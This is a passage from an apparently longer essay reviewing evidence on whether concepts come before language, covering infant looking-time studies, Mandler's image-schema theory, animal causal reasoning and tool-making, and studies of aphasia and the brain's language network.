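*Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, a reply to Block by the philosopher E. J. Green, challenges both halves of the evidence. Faster eye movements across a boundary may not mean that infants represent categories. A few typical shades might act as magnets, pulling the appearance of nearby shades towards them. In a made-up example, typical green is at 0 on a scale, typical blue is at 10, and every shade looks 20% closer to the nearer of the two than it is. Shades 2 and 4 then look like 1.6 and 3.2, a difference of 1.6, while shades 4 and 6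 look like 3.2 and 6.8, a difference of 3.6. The second pair looks more than twice as different as the first, although nothing in the system represents green or blue in general. Green adds that the boredom experiments depend on memory, so the categories they reveal may not come from perception.

Green also argues that infants do use colour if the change is striking enough. Kaldy and Blaser (2009) first measured which colour and shape differences attracted nine-month-olds' attention equally. They then hid an object for two seconds and revealed a different one. Infants looked longer at both kinds of change, and the effect of colour lasted over three trials while the effect of shape faded after the first. So infants in the earlier studies may have registered the ball's colour and missed the change, or noticed the change and thought it unimportant, since things often look different in colour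 when they move into shadow.

Training has a similar effect. Wilcox and colleagues showed infants a red cup used for pouring salt and a green cup used for pounding a peg. After two rounds, infants aged nine and a half months looked longer when a red ball turned green, and after three rounds so did infants aged seven and a half months. Block replies that the infants may have acquired something like colour concepts from the training. Beck, in a 2023 review of Block's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds this hard to reconcile with such fast learning. He suggests that the infants already had the concepts but relied on shape, which is usually a better guide to whether an object is the same one. His suggestion is strictly compatible with Block's argument, which requires only that the concepts were inactive. Kaldy and Blaser's results are a more serious problem for the argument because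 their infants had no training.

Block's distinction is sound even if infants are a poor example of it. A camera that groups pixels by colour perceives nothing, but it shows that grouping by colour is different from reasoning about colour. Block and the critics also disagree less about language than they seem to. Block puts the first signs of colour concepts at 11 or 12 months and colour words at around three years. Block also cites a 1994 study by Soja, in which many two-year-olds who did no better than chance with colour words could still use colour to tell their own toy from an experimenter's. In 1980, Rice needed more than 1,000 trials to teach most of a group of two- and three-year-olds the difference between "red" and "green". Children therefore don't need the word "red" to form the concept. It is harder to say whether they need any language at all. Bergelson and Swingley found in 2012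 that infants already understand some common nouns at six to nine months, and the infants who reacted to colour in the experiments above were between seven and a half and nine and a half months old. Even if Green is right that these infants had colour concepts, the experiments don't show that the concepts came before any understanding of words.

Beck also thinks that Block leaves out a large class of minds. Long-tailed hummingbirds time their visits to distant flowers by combining how fast each one refills with how long ago they emptied it. This isn't perception, because they can't see the nectar, but it doesn't require logic or sentence-like thoughts either. Beck proposes instead that perception lasts only while something stimulates the senses, whereas thinking can continue without that stimulation. On that view, a robot that remembered the colour of a hidden cup would be doing more than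 seeing.

### What would count as having the concept

These positions give different verdicts on an agent that puts red cups on one side and blue cups on the other.

| Position | Does the agent have the concept "red"? |
| --- | --- |
| Davidson | No, unless it has a language and understands that it could be wrong about a cup |
| Evans | Only if it can combine "red" with everything else it can think about |
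| Camp | To the extent that it can recombine "red" and use it away from the cups |
| Quilty-Dunn and colleagues | Yes, if it has a separate symbol for red that can enter into other thoughts |
| Barsalou | Yes, if it can re-run the colour when nothing red is in view |
| Bermúdez | It can have wordless thoughts about red cups, but "not red" requires language |
| Block | Sorting doesn't settle it, since the agent may only see red and never reason with it |

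Apart from Davidson's, all of them point to abilities that an experimenter can test without using words:

- Reuse: an agent that learned from red cups should pick out red bowls, and red cups of a new shade or under a yellow lamp.
- Recombination: if it has practised moving red cups to the tray and blue plates to the shelf, it should also understand a state pair in which blue plates go to the tray.
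- Use when the object is absent: it should remember that the cup in the closed cupboard is red, and go there when it needs a red one. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug play devices*, stresses that people use concepts to work out what to do without any prompt from what is in front of them, although most experiments test only how they categorise what they see.
- Role in inference: suppose the agent knows that one of two closed cupboards holds a red cup and the other a blue one. If it opens the first and finds the blue cup, it should go straight to the second for the red one. This is a demanding test. According to Beck, infants fail even the simplest tasks of this form before 17 months, and don't pass a harder version until they are three.

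## What can infants represent before they speak?

Psychologists can test only parts of the kitchen task with infants, because a five-month-old can't carry cups to a tray or say what two pictures show. An agent that understood the pictures would represent where the cups are in relation to the tray, what the person moving them wanted, what caused the change, and how one change builds on another. Most of the evidence that infants represent any of this comes from measuring how long they look at things.

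### What longer looking can show

Experimenters use looking time in two main ways. In *habituation*, they show infants similar events until the infants get bored and look away, then show something new. If the infants start looking again, they have noticed a difference. In *violation of expectation*, experimenters stage one event that makes sense and another that shouldn't be possible, and compare how long infants look at each.

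*Measuring inhibitory control in children and adults* recounts the best-known use of the second method, an experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn. Four- and five-month-olds saw one Mickey Mouse figure join another behind a screen. They looked longer when the screen came down to show one or three figures than when it showed two. Wynn concluded that infants calculate exact sums. The result is robust, but psychologists disagree about what it means. Infants who tracked each figure separately would also notice a missing one, without any idea of number.

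Longer looking shows that infants registered a difference, but not how they represented it. Mandler (2012) points out in *On the Spatial Foundations of the Conceptual System and Its Enrichment* that infants would presumably look longer at a person who moved like a cat, but might have no idea what was odd about it. Research on mental rotation has the same problem. *Minding the gap* argues that infants are rotating an object in their minds if they prefer its mirror image to a new view of the object itself. Others want the evidence psychologists rely on in adults, which is that larger rotations take longer, but nobody has found a way to measure this in infants.

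Infants' mistakes can be more informative than their successes. At two and a half to three months, infants don't expect to see an object that moves behind a screen appear in an opening, even a very wide opening. By three and a half months, they are surprised if it doesn't appear. Mandler argues that the younger infants have drawn an overly simple conclusion, that anything behind a screen is out of sight. Visual habit is a poor explanation for this mistake, because everyday experience of objects passing behind other things would have taught infants to expect the object in the opening.

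Researchers can also watch what infants do. *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* (Alessandroni and Rodríguez, 2020) reviewed 281 studies of children up to two years old, and several of the methods it found have children sort, touch or examine objects. Imitation after a delay is especially useful because the event is no longer in view. Six-month-olds can copy a single action they saw earlier, and nine-month-olds can copy a series of actions in the right order. Adults with amnesia can't copy a series after a delay, so Mandler takes success at this task as evidence that infants bring the past event to mind.

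### In, on and tightly in

Hespos and Spelke (2004), in *Conceptual precursors to language*, tested a distinction that English doesn't mark. Korean has a verb for fitting things together tightly, which covers both a cassette going into its case and a lid snapping onto a container. English speakers say "in" for the first and "on" for the second. If people learned such distinctions only from their language, five-month-olds in English-speaking homes should ignore how tightly things fit.

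Infants notice whether objects fit together tightly or loosely. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Which comes first, language or thought?* (2004), Hespos and Spelke showed infants cylinders going into or onto containers until the infants got bored. Some infants saw tight fits and others saw loose ones. When the researchers changed the kind of fit, the infants' interest revived. Adult English speakers, unlike adult Korean speakers, did not detect the distinction.

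Infants also use the fit between an object and its container to predict how the container will behave when someone moves the object, as the Harvard Gazette reports from other experiments. A prediction about something they haven't yet seen is better evidence of a concept than renewed interest, which on its own could reflect a perceptual category of the kind Block described for colours.

Infants develop the concepts of "in" and "on" early, though "on" takes some time to become accurate. In *How to Build a Baby*, Mandler describes experiments by Renée Baillargeon and colleagues in which three-month-olds expected an object to stay up if it was fully in contact with a surface. Five-month-olds expected it to stay up if any part of it touched the surface. By six months, infants had begun to distinguish an object with 15% of its base on the surface, which should fall, from one with 70%. Mandler also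 cites a 1991 finding by Kolstad that infants aged five and a half months were surprised when a container without a bottom appeared to hold something.

### How an event might become a concept

In Mandler's theory, infants form concepts of such events by attending to them, particularly to things that move, and simplifying what they see into spatial patterns. Mandler calls this process *perceptual meaning analysis* and the patterns *image schemas*. An image schema leaves out most of the detail, such as the shape and colour of a cup. Infants aren't conscious of the schema, but they can use it to form a sketchy mental image of a cup that is out of sight.

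People see a great deal without analysing it. Mandler had seen faces since infancy but noticed only as an adult that most people's ears are level with their eyes. According to Mandler's theory, infants analyse what holds their attention, which in the first months is mostly movement.

The 2012 version of the theory has 16 basic patterns, including THING, PATH, CONTACT and CONTAINER. Containment shows how they work. A container has an inside, an outside and a boundary between them, and none of these makes sense without the others. Infants have many chances to analyse this pattern, for example when they watch milk going into a cup. If they watched someone put a cup in an open cupboard and shut the door, they could simplify the event like this:

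| What the infant sees | Basic patterns in Mandler's list |
| --- | --- |
| A hand takes hold of the cup and it starts to move | THING, CONTACT, START PATH |
| The cup moves towards the cupboard | PATH TO, CONTAINER |
| It passes through the opening and stops | INTO, END PATH |
| The door shuts | MOVE OUT OF SIGHT |
| The cup is still there, unseen | IN, not SEEN |

The same description would fit an apple going into a lidded bowl, so infants could reuse the concept with new objects. The concept also supports simple reasoning. A thing is either in the container or out of it, and if a cup is in a box and the box is in a cupboard, the cup is in the cupboard. Mandler follows the linguist George Lakoff in suggesting that people's later understanding of logic grows out of such facts about containers. If so, infants could get a simple form of "not" from seeing that a cup is outside a cupboard, without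 the sentences that Bermúdez thinks "not" requires.

More complex concepts combine the basic patterns. A tight fit, for example, is IN plus BLOCKED MOTION. The first concept of an animal is of something that starts moving without contact and interacts with other things from a distance. Mandler originally treated support as an image schema in which one thing is above another. She later reduced its earliest form to contact without movement, partly because young infants accept objects "supported" by vertical surfaces. An infant with only this concept would count a cup stuck to the underside of a tray as being on it.

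The list leaves out force, colour and other people's thoughts. Mandler expects infants to add force once they start pushing against heavy things, from about seven months. Colour has no spatial structure, so Mandler predicts that infants can't form a concept of it until they have language. That prediction looks doubtful, given the two-year-olds who recognised their own toys by colour without knowing the colour words. The rest of the theory is hard to test directly because nobody can observe an image schema. Mandler also chose the basic patterns to fit existing experiments on what infants notice, so those experiments can't independently confirm the list.

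The main alternative among researchers who credit infants with early concepts is *core knowledge*, the idea that people are born with separate systems for understanding different subjects. Saxe (2006), in *Five month old infants know humans are solid like inanimate objects*, describes two such systems, one for physical objects and one for minds. Elizabeth Spelke has proposed four, adding geometry and number. Kuhlmeier, Bloom and Wynn gave the two-system view some support in 2004, when they reported that five-month-olds expect objects, but not people, to move along continuous paths. But infants of that age do know that people are solid, as Saxe's title states, so they apply at least some of what they know about objects to people.

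Susan Carey, another defender of core knowledge, objects that no analysis of movement could produce the idea of an agent with intentions. Mandler agrees but says infants add that idea later, by connecting movements they have seen with their own feeling of trying to do something.

### Are the first categories only perceptual?

Other researchers doubt that these early categories are concepts. Paul Quinn and Peter Eimas wrote in 1986 that infants' categories are "sensory in nature". On this view, infants first group things by how they look, and those groups gradually become concepts as children learn more about what belongs in them. By three months, infants who have seen a series of cats look longer at a dog, and infants who have seen a series of chairs look longer at a table, but they don't need to know what cats or chairs are to do this.

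Some findings about adults could also support the perceptual view. *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup* points out that when an object breaks up in a way that surprises infants, adults lose track of it too. Adult vision also quickly distinguishes an object going into a container from one going behind a screen. Perhaps containment begins as something the visual system detects, and infants learn to think about it only later.

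Mandler replies that infants' categories often don't follow appearance. In tests where infants handle toys, seven-month-olds treat animals and vehicles as different kinds of thing, although animals vary greatly in appearance. Nine-month-olds distinguish birds from aeroplanes, which have similar shapes, but don't treat dogs as different from rabbits, or chairs as different from tables. If they were relying on the same visual similarities as in the looking tests, they should also distinguish dogs from rabbits.

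This evidence has gaps. Infants could still separate toy animals from toy vehicles by sight, because the animals have faces and the vehicles have wheels. *The spatial foundations of the conceptual system* (Mandler, 2010) cites a simple neural network that learned to distinguish animals from inanimate things using patterns much like those in the theory. Supporters of the perceptual view could take this as a sign that ordinary gradual learning is enough.

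Mandler considers imitation a better test. An experimenter gives a toy dog a drink, then takes the dog away and offers the infant other toys. Infants aged 9 to 14 months are as likely to give the drink to a cat or a rabbit as to another dog. Even if they notice the differences and think that any of these animals can drink, they would be choosing by what animals do, which is difficult to explain if their categories are only visual. The perceptual view therefore seems right about the cats and dogs at three months, but less convincing about the choices infants make from nine months.

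In the same kind of test, children learn to distinguish cups from pans only between 14 and 20 months. So a younger infant who understood that something had to go to the tray might apply the rule to containers in general and bring the pans too.

### Goals and causes

In 1998, the psychologist Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that repeatedly reached for one of two toys. After Woodward swapped the toys' positions, the infants looked longer when the hand followed its old path to the other toy than when it took a new path to the original toy. They had apparently remembered which toy the hand reached for rather than the path it took. Infants can do this by five months, and they do it more readily for hands than for tool-like claws.

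Practice helps even younger infants. In a 2005 experiment by Sommerville, Woodward and Needham, three-month-olds wore Velcro-covered mittens that let them pick up toys they couldn't yet grasp. Afterwards they were better at recognising that somebody else's reach had a goal. But infants usually understand other people's reaches before they can do much with their own hands, which supports Mandler's view that they learn mainly by watching.

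György Gergely and colleagues (1995) tested whether infants expect a goal-directed movement to be efficient. They showed 12-month-olds a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at a straight path. Novelty can't explain this, because the straight path was the new movement. The infants seem to have expected the circle to take the most direct route available.

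Mandler doubts that such results show an understanding of what anyone wants. Five-month-olds also attribute a goal to a box if it starts moving by itself and repeatedly goes straight to the same object. Six-month-olds do so if the box takes different routes around a barrier. The idea of "moving to" something is enough to explain this, and it requires only a starting point, a path, an endpoint and contact. On Mandler's account, infants add the idea of trying at around 8 to 10 months. That is roughly when they begin to understand other people's failed attempts, in which the path never reaches the goal.

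A younger infant could therefore represent where the red cups were going without representing why anyone wanted them there. All these infants also saw the movement itself. George's two pictures don't show the path, which, on Mandler's theory, infants use to form their first ideas of goals, so infants who succeed with moving scenes may not succeed with a pair of photographs.

An experiment by Muentener and Carey (2010) resembled the photographs more closely because it hid the moment of change. Eight-month-olds saw a toy train go behind a screen that partly hid a block. The block then moved, collapsed or began to play music. The researchers then removed the screen and repeated the events, with the train either touching the block or stopping short of it. When the block moved, the infants looked longer if the train had stopped short, as though they expected contact. When the block collapsed or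 played music, they showed no such expectation. But when a hand replaced the train, they looked longer if the hand had stopped short, including when the block collapsed or played music.

Muentener and Carey concluded that the infants thought the hand caused the collapse or the music. Mandler's simpler explanation is that eight-month-olds have learned that hands affect objects only by touching them. They could know this without thinking that the hand made the music play. Mandler predicts that infants of this age or younger won't connect such changes with a cause unless a hand is involved. On either interpretation, infants treat a change of position differently from other changes of state. An eight-month-old who found cups on a tray might look for whatever had moved them, but wouldn't necessarily look for what had made them dirty.

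### Comparing and combining changes

Comparing two pictures means noticing what has stayed the same and what is different. *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy* (Hochmann, 2022) reports six experiments that used pupil size to test whether 192 infants aged 10 to 12 months noticed that all the syllables in a sequence were the same. The infants succeeded with four syllables, and recognised the pattern in new sequences, but failed with five or six. This limit suggests that they had to keep each syllable in mind, because the number of syllables shouldn't matter if they had a single mental symbol for "same".

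Infants may begin to represent "different" later than "same". *How do babies combine mental representations*, a CORDIS summary of a European research project, reports that 14-month-olds could represent "same", but that the researchers found no evidence that they represented or used "different". However, an infant doesn't need a general concept of difference to notice that a cup has moved, because registering that particular mismatch is enough.

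Many tasks also involve more than one change, such as washing a cup and then putting it on a tray. In *Limits on composition of conceptual operations in 9-month-olds*, Piantadosi, Palmeri and Aslin (2018) tested whether infants can work out the result of two changes they have only seen separately. The infants watched objects go behind a screen and come out with one feature changed, with a different feature changing in each of two events. When the researchers combined the two changes, the infants didn't seem to expect the result. A second experiment showed that they could keep track of both changes as long as they didn't have to combine them. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that infants have difficulty updating their idea of a hidden object more than once.

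*Compositional Reasoning in Early Childhood* (Piantadosi and Aslin, 2016) found that children aged three and a half to four and a half could predict the result of combining two new changes without training on the combination. More recent experiments have looked for this ability at younger ages.

In *Function composition in human infants*, Pomiechowska, Teglas and Kovacs (2024) showed 48 infants aged 15 months a tool with two handles. One handle changed an object into a different kind, and the other duplicated it. After the infants had learned what each handle did, someone used both at once, and the infants looked longer if the outcome didn't match the combined effects. This is good evidence that infants can combine two effects, although the changes happened together, so the infants didn't have to work out an intermediate state.

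*Early emerging combinatorial thought* reports a similar ability at about 12 months. Infants learned that "mize" meant one and "padu" meant two. When they heard "padu duck", they looked more at a pair of ducks than at one duck or a pair of balls. They could combine a number with a kind of object, but a phrase had prompted them to do so.

*The development of compositionality in language and thought* (Dautriche, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim about younger infants. It argues that in their first year, infants can apply one mental operation to the result of another, or to a new object, before they begin to understand combinations of words in their second. An experiment in *Compositional Thought Before Compositional Language* (Zhu, Bergelson and Snedeker, 2026) illustrates that the evidence from a sequence of two changes is weaker than this claim suggests.

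Infants aged 9 to 11 months learned two actions separately over Zoom. A push moved an object from one side of a stage to the other, and a smasher crushed anything on its own side. An object that started on the safe side was crushed if the push came first, because the push moved it under the smasher, but survived if the smasher came down first. The infants then watched the two actions in sequence with the object hidden, and finally saw whether it was intact.

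In two experiments, with 16 and 32 infants, infants' looking at the two outcomes depended on the order of the actions. Zhu and colleagues concluded that infants can combine actions in thought before they have learned a language. But the results in their supporting information (Zhu, Bergelson and Snedeker, 2026) call for caution about this conclusion. The infants did well when the smasher came first (p = .011 over both experiments), but they could have done so by ignoring the smasher, since it changed nothing. When the push came first, they needed to remember the object's new position and apply the second action to it. A third experiment repeated this version, and the 39 infants tested on it across all three experiments showed no reliable difference in looking between the outcomes (p = .25).

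Keeping track of the new position may demand too much memory, since adults were also slower when the push came first. But so far, infants under a year old have not reliably passed the version in which one change builds on another. If you washed a cup and then moved it to a tray, they might understand each step but be unable to predict that a clean cup would end up there.

### Ruling out an alternative

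An infant might also have to work out something that neither picture shows. In 2018, Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues tested a simple case of this in *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants*, on 12- and 19-month-olds, with 24 infants in each experiment. The infants saw two objects whose tops looked identical, such as a doll and an umbrella. A screen hid both, and a cup scooped one up so that only its top was visible. Then the screen dropped to reveal the umbrella, so the object in the cup had to be the doll.

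After the umbrella had left, the infants saw what was in the cup. The 12-month-olds looked for 7.6 seconds on average if it held an umbrella and 6.2 seconds if it held the doll. The 19-month-olds looked for 10.5 and 7.7 seconds. Two more experiments reversed the final sequence to check whether the infants were just reacting to seeing an umbrella twice in a row. The umbrella came out from behind the screen and went back, and then either the umbrella or the doll came out. Now the repeated umbrella was the possible outcome, because the doll should have been in the cup. Infants of both ages looked longer at the doll.

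Jasbi (2019) argues that infants may have tracked how many objects there were and where, without using logic. If one of two objects has left the screen, infants should be surprised to see two different objects come out from behind it, even if they never drew a conclusion about what was in the cup.

The better evidence for an inference comes from infants' reactions when the umbrella appeared. Their pupils grew larger, a common sign of mental effort, when they had not seen which object went into the cup than when they had. They also shifted their gaze from the visible object to the cup more often, in 71% of trials compared with 50%. Uncertainty about the cup might have drawn their attention without any inference, but these reactions also helped to predict which infants would later notice the impossible outcome, and only when an inference was necessary. Adults showed similar reactions in the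 same scenes.

If the infants were reasoning by elimination, they were doing it earlier than Beck's figure of 17 months. *Thinking about possibilities* describes a similar conflict. Newer measurements of pupil size suggest that 14-month-olds can represent two possibilities at once, while children under four often fail to prepare for both. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues think young children may understand the possibilities but have trouble planning for them. Alternatively, infants may keep track of possibilities without being able to reason about them deliberately. Such infants might look surprised to find a second blue cup, but they wouldn't know to open the other cupboard for the red one.

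## What do animals and people who have lost language show?

Infants start to understand words in their first year, so it is hard to be sure that any concept they have came before language. This problem doesn't arise with animals, which have no language unless someone tries to teach them one. Adults who have lost language through brain damage can do tasks that are far too hard for infants.

### An apple, a gap and a cut apple

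The closest animal version of George's task is about 50 years old. Premack (1980), in *Representational Capacity and Accessibility of Knowledge*, describes laying out a whole apple, a blank space and a cut apple in front of a chimpanzee, which could fill the space with a knife, a bowl of water or a pencil. Other sequences went from a dry sponge to a wet one, and from clean paper to paper with writing on it. Three of the four chimpanzees, including Sarah, chose the right tools as soon as they were used to the format. Premack gives no trial counts or scores, so we can't calculate how far they exceeded the one in three expected from guessing.

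The sequences were as ambiguous as any pair of start and end states. As Premack points out, the apples could be read as "red, blank, red" or "one, blank, two", and a knife is also a long, shiny object. The chimpanzees consistently chose as if their task was to pick the tool that makes the change, even though the sequences showed neither the cutting nor anyone doing it. Mandler thinks infants get their first ideas about events from watching movement, but these adult apes could choose the tool after seeing only the start and end states.

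To test whether the chimpanzees had simply learned that knives go with apples, Premack gave them combinations they had never seen, including apples with writing on them and sponges cut in half. They did equally well. But these controls don't rule out a simpler strategy. An ape could get every answer right without noticing a change if it ignored the first object and chose the knife for anything cut, the water for anything wet and the pencil for anything with marks on it.

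Das Gupta and Bryant (1989) closed this gap in *Young Children's Causal Inferences* by showing children a broken cup, then the same broken cup, now wet. Water explains the difference between the two, while a hammer explains only why the cup is broken. Four-year-olds were much better at this than three-year-olds, who seemed to look for a cause of whatever was odd about the final cup. An agent with that weakness might see a plate that was dirty in both kitchen pictures and conclude that dirtying it was part of the task.

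### Did the apes need symbols?

Premack's successful chimpanzees had learned to use pieces of plastic as words. One piece, a small blue triangle, stood for an apple. When Premack asked a chimpanzee about the triangle's features, it chose red and round. Chimpanzees without this training did worse on several kinds of abstract problem. They could match an apple to an apple, but could not match a pair of identical objects to another identical pair. Both groups included bright and slow animals, so talent probably doesn't explain the difference.

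According to Premack (1983), in *The codes of man and beasts*, the training seemed to help chimpanzees complete sequences like the one with the apple, solve analogies and match proportions between unlike objects. It did not help them work out where things were. Premack proposed that an animal can represent places with mental images but needs a more abstract code to compare relations. In his view, training can't create such a code but can help a species that already has one to use it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett found this broadly plausible in his commentary, *Intellectual Codes* (1983).

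The finding therefore supports both sides. Sarah had hardly any grammar, so reading a before-and-after sequence doesn't require a human language. But if only symbol-trained apes can do it, something like words may still be necessary. Premack (1986) took the first view in *Pangloss to Cyrano de Bergerac*, writing that nonhuman primates learn without language to read causal relations in a situation, but in the same essay he credited language-trained apes with completing pictures of actions. The training also gave the apes years of practice at working out what a person with a row of objects wanted from them. A fair comparison would give other apes equally long training on puzzles without symbols.

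Animals with no such training have passed easier tests. The Harvard Gazette reports that Marc Hauser and Bailey Spaulding tested free-ranging rhesus monkeys on an island off Puerto Rico with an apple, a knife and a glass of water. The monkeys looked longer when the water seemed to have halved the apple than when the knife did. Harvard later found that Hauser had committed scientific misconduct in other experiments, so this result is weak evidence until an independent team repeats it.

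O'Connell and Dunbar, in *The perception of causality in chimpanzees (Pan spp.)*, adapted a looking-time test designed for infants. Their chimpanzees watched a hand moving food, a person pushing another off a chair to get food, and a film of chimpanzees catching and eating a monkey. When the event changed, they looked longer, as infants do. A switch from a natural sequence to an unnatural one increased looking time more than the reverse. Novelty can't explain that difference, since both switches showed something new. But this test was easier than choosing a tool to fill a gap, because the chimpanzees saw the events happen and only had to notice that one was odd.

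*What happened?*, a 2021 study, tested whether capuchins and preschool children could find a reward by working backwards from the visible traces of an event. At first the capuchins did about as well as the younger children. With more trials they learned to choose the correct cup, and they still chose it when the order of events was reversed. They stayed at chance when the traces had only an arbitrary connection with the reward. So untrained monkeys can use the state after an event to work out what happened, though they need practice.

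### Causes or just associations?

An animal that has often seen one thing follow another can behave as if it understood the cause. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, tested this possibility with two strings, each tied to a piece of food. One string had a five-centimetre gap in the middle. Eight of twelve chimpanzees and bonobos learned to pull the unbroken string.

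In another version, a lid hid the middle of the real strings, and the researchers stuck one whole and one broken string on top of it, directly above the real ones. The visual clue and the result of pulling were the same, so an ape learning by association should have done about as well. None of the twelve solved this version in 100 trials. A real break in the string therefore mattered to them beyond its appearance. *Chimpanzee problem-solving* (2011) similarly reports that chimpanzees found it easier to tell what an object contained from its causal properties than from an arbitrary cue.

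Seed and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge: how things look, how they work (a solid object can't pass through another), and what an arbitrary sign stands for. The apes seemed to have the second level but not the third. Children found the lid difficult too. Without first seeing the uncovered strings, only three of six children aged six and a half solved the task. The distinction matters for George's task because his two photographs are also signs, whereas Premack's chimpanzees worked with actual apples and sponges. An agent may understand what happens to cups and still not realise that a photograph of one kitchen is meant to show what to do in another.

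Apes also have trouble when they can't see the cause. In *Inferring Unseen Causes*, Civelek, Call and Seed (2020) dropped a reward through an opaque forked tube into one of two cups, and a sound indicated which. Children aged four and over did better when the sound came after the drop, so that the falling reward could have caused it, than when the sound came first. Eleven chimpanzees performed at chance in both conditions, as did three-year-olds, though causal language helped the three-year-olds in a simpler version. The chimpanzees may have had trouble with sounds rather than causes. In *Great apes and children infer causal relations* (Volter et al., 2016), apes could work out causes from which things varied together. But when they had to reinterpret earlier evidence, they succeeded only if they had produced the effects themselves, whereas three-year-olds could also learn from watching the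 experimenter.

In the test that most resembles the two closed cupboards, an experimenter hides food in one of two cups and then shows a chimpanzee that the other is empty. According to Engelmann et al., chimpanzees choose the cup with the food nearly every time. They may be reasoning "this one or that one; not this one; so that one", but they would do just as well by avoiding any cup they had seen was empty.

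Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue that no experiment of this kind can settle the matter, because all of them rely on the same unjustified assumption. The task has to be familiar enough for the animal to make sense of it, yet so unfamiliar that past experience can't explain success, and nobody has a principled way of finding that balance. They are right that a chimpanzee may have learned about broken strings from broken branches. But an agent can draw on past experience in the kitchen task. It has to pick out what matters in that experience and ignore the rest, as the apes did with the strings.

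### Remembering a goal that is out of sight

An agent carrying cups to another room has to remember what the end picture looked like. *Causal Reasoning and Event Cognition as Evolutionary Determinants of Language Structure* (2021) calls a mental representation *cued* if it refers to something present or very recent, and *detached* otherwise. A chimpanzee cracking a nut on one stone with another needs only cued representations, since both stones are in front of it.

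In *Mental template matching is a potential cultural transmission mechanism*, Jelbert, Hosking and colleagues (2018) looked for a more detached kind of representation in New Caledonian crows, which make several kinds of tool in the wild. Eight crows learned to drop pieces of card into a vending machine for meat. For a while the machine gave meat only for large pieces, 40 by 60 millimetres, or only for small ones, 15 by 25. Then the researchers replaced the pieces with big sheets of card that the crows could tear up. Later the researchers repeated the procedure with the other size.

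The crows tore pieces that were on average 2.47 times larger in area after large pieces had earned a reward than after small ones had. Six of the eight crows showed a significant difference, and the two that didn't were juveniles. During the test, the machine gave a reward for a random half of the pieces, whatever their size, so the crows couldn't have learned the right size then. No one had previously rewarded them for tearing one size rather than another either, because they had only chosen between ready-made pieces.

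The large template had 6.4 times the area of the small one, so most of the crows adjusted the size of their pieces in the right direction without matching the templates closely. They may have remembered only "big" or "small". An adult called Emma did better, with 39 of her 40 pieces closer to the correct template than to the other, and she sometimes trimmed a piece that was too long before using it. Three hooded crows, a species that doesn't specialise in tools, also passed (Smirnova, Bulgakova and colleagues, 2024, *Hooded crows (Corvus cornix) manufacture objects relative to a mental template*). Their large pieces were 8.3, 2.8 and 1.8 times the area of their small ones.

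There is still an associative explanation. Perhaps the crows had come to like the look of large pieces, and tore at random until they saw one they liked. The hooded crows did sometimes discard a piece and tear another. *Object manufacture based on a memorized template*, which reports a version of the experiment with cockatoos, distinguishes recognising something from recalling it when it isn't there. Tearing at random until a piece looks right would require only recognition. Checking whether a crow's first bite is already in the right place for the size it needs could separate the two. Even recognition would involve comparing the card with a memory of an absent piece, which is useful for reaching a goal, but the memory didn't have to last long, because the crows had handled the correct size about 30 to 90 seconds before each test.

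Studies of animals that save tools cover much longer periods. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes Save Tools for Future Use*, found that bonobos and orangutans would take a suitable tool away and bring it back up to 14 hours later. Smirnova and colleagues cite a study in which ravens planned for tool use and bartering up to 17 hours ahead. The associative explanation for these results is that a tool that has often led to food becomes attractive in itself, so an animal might keep it without thinking about the future.

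To rule out a general liking for tools, an experiment has to make the right choice depend on which task is coming. Boeckle and colleagues (2020) did this in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. Their crows saw a baited apparatus, chose among five objects five minutes later, and got access to the apparatus ten minutes after that. They picked the tool that fitted the apparatus they had seen and ignored others that had been useful before. This is better evidence of planning than a long delay is. It shows that the crows remembered a future task, but they didn't necessarily picture how things should look when the task was done.

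### Adults who have lost language

Some researchers think language explains what apes can't do. Anne Reboul's 2005 paper for the Institute for Cognitive Science's *Causality* workshop describes an experiment in which children and chimpanzees had to stand blocks on end. One block looked normal but had a hidden weight that made it fall over. The chimpanzees didn't examine it to find out why, but 61% of the children did. Jennifer Vonk and Daniel Povinelli suggested that only humans reason about things they can't observe, and that this ability evolved together with language.

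Studies of people with aphasia show that an adult can reason about causes and other people's beliefs without much working language. Varley and Siegal (2000) tested a man with severe agrammatic aphasia, who had lost the ability to build sentences or understand their grammar. He could still do both kinds of reasoning. Reboul cites several studies by Rosemary Varley's group with the same conclusion. But agrammatic patients often keep many of their words, so these results are better evidence about the role of grammar than about the role of individual words such as "cup".

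Brain imaging can show whether healthy people use their language areas when they think. The *language network* is a group of areas, mainly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that become active when someone understands or produces sentences. In *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain*, Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011) located these areas separately in each participant and then gave the participants other tasks. Most of the areas responded little or not at all to arithmetic, working-memory tasks or music. Kean and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about formal logic in *Evidence from Formal Logical Reasoning Reveals that the Language of Thought is not Natural Language*. Their conclusion poses a problem for Bermúdez's claim that thinking "not" requires sentences, at least in adults.

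The results for pictures of events are more mixed. In *The language network is recruited but not required for nonverbal event semantics* (2021), Ivanova and colleagues scanned people while they judged whether drawings of one character doing something to another showed plausible events. The language network responded strongly, though less than it did to sentences. The researchers then tested two people with global aphasia, who had massive damage to these areas. They were very bad at matching sentences to pictures, but almost as good as other people at judging the drawings. Imaging alone could not have shown whether the task requires the language network, because an area can be active without being needed. A healthy adult looking at George's photographs may therefore put them into words automatically, without needing the words to understand them.

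Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) use this kind of evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. They argue that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for thought, because people can think after losing language, and others reason poorly although their language is intact. They add that languages seem well designed for communication. For example, common words tend to be short, which saves effort. The first argument is the strongest. The last is weaker, since something that evolved for communication could also help people think.

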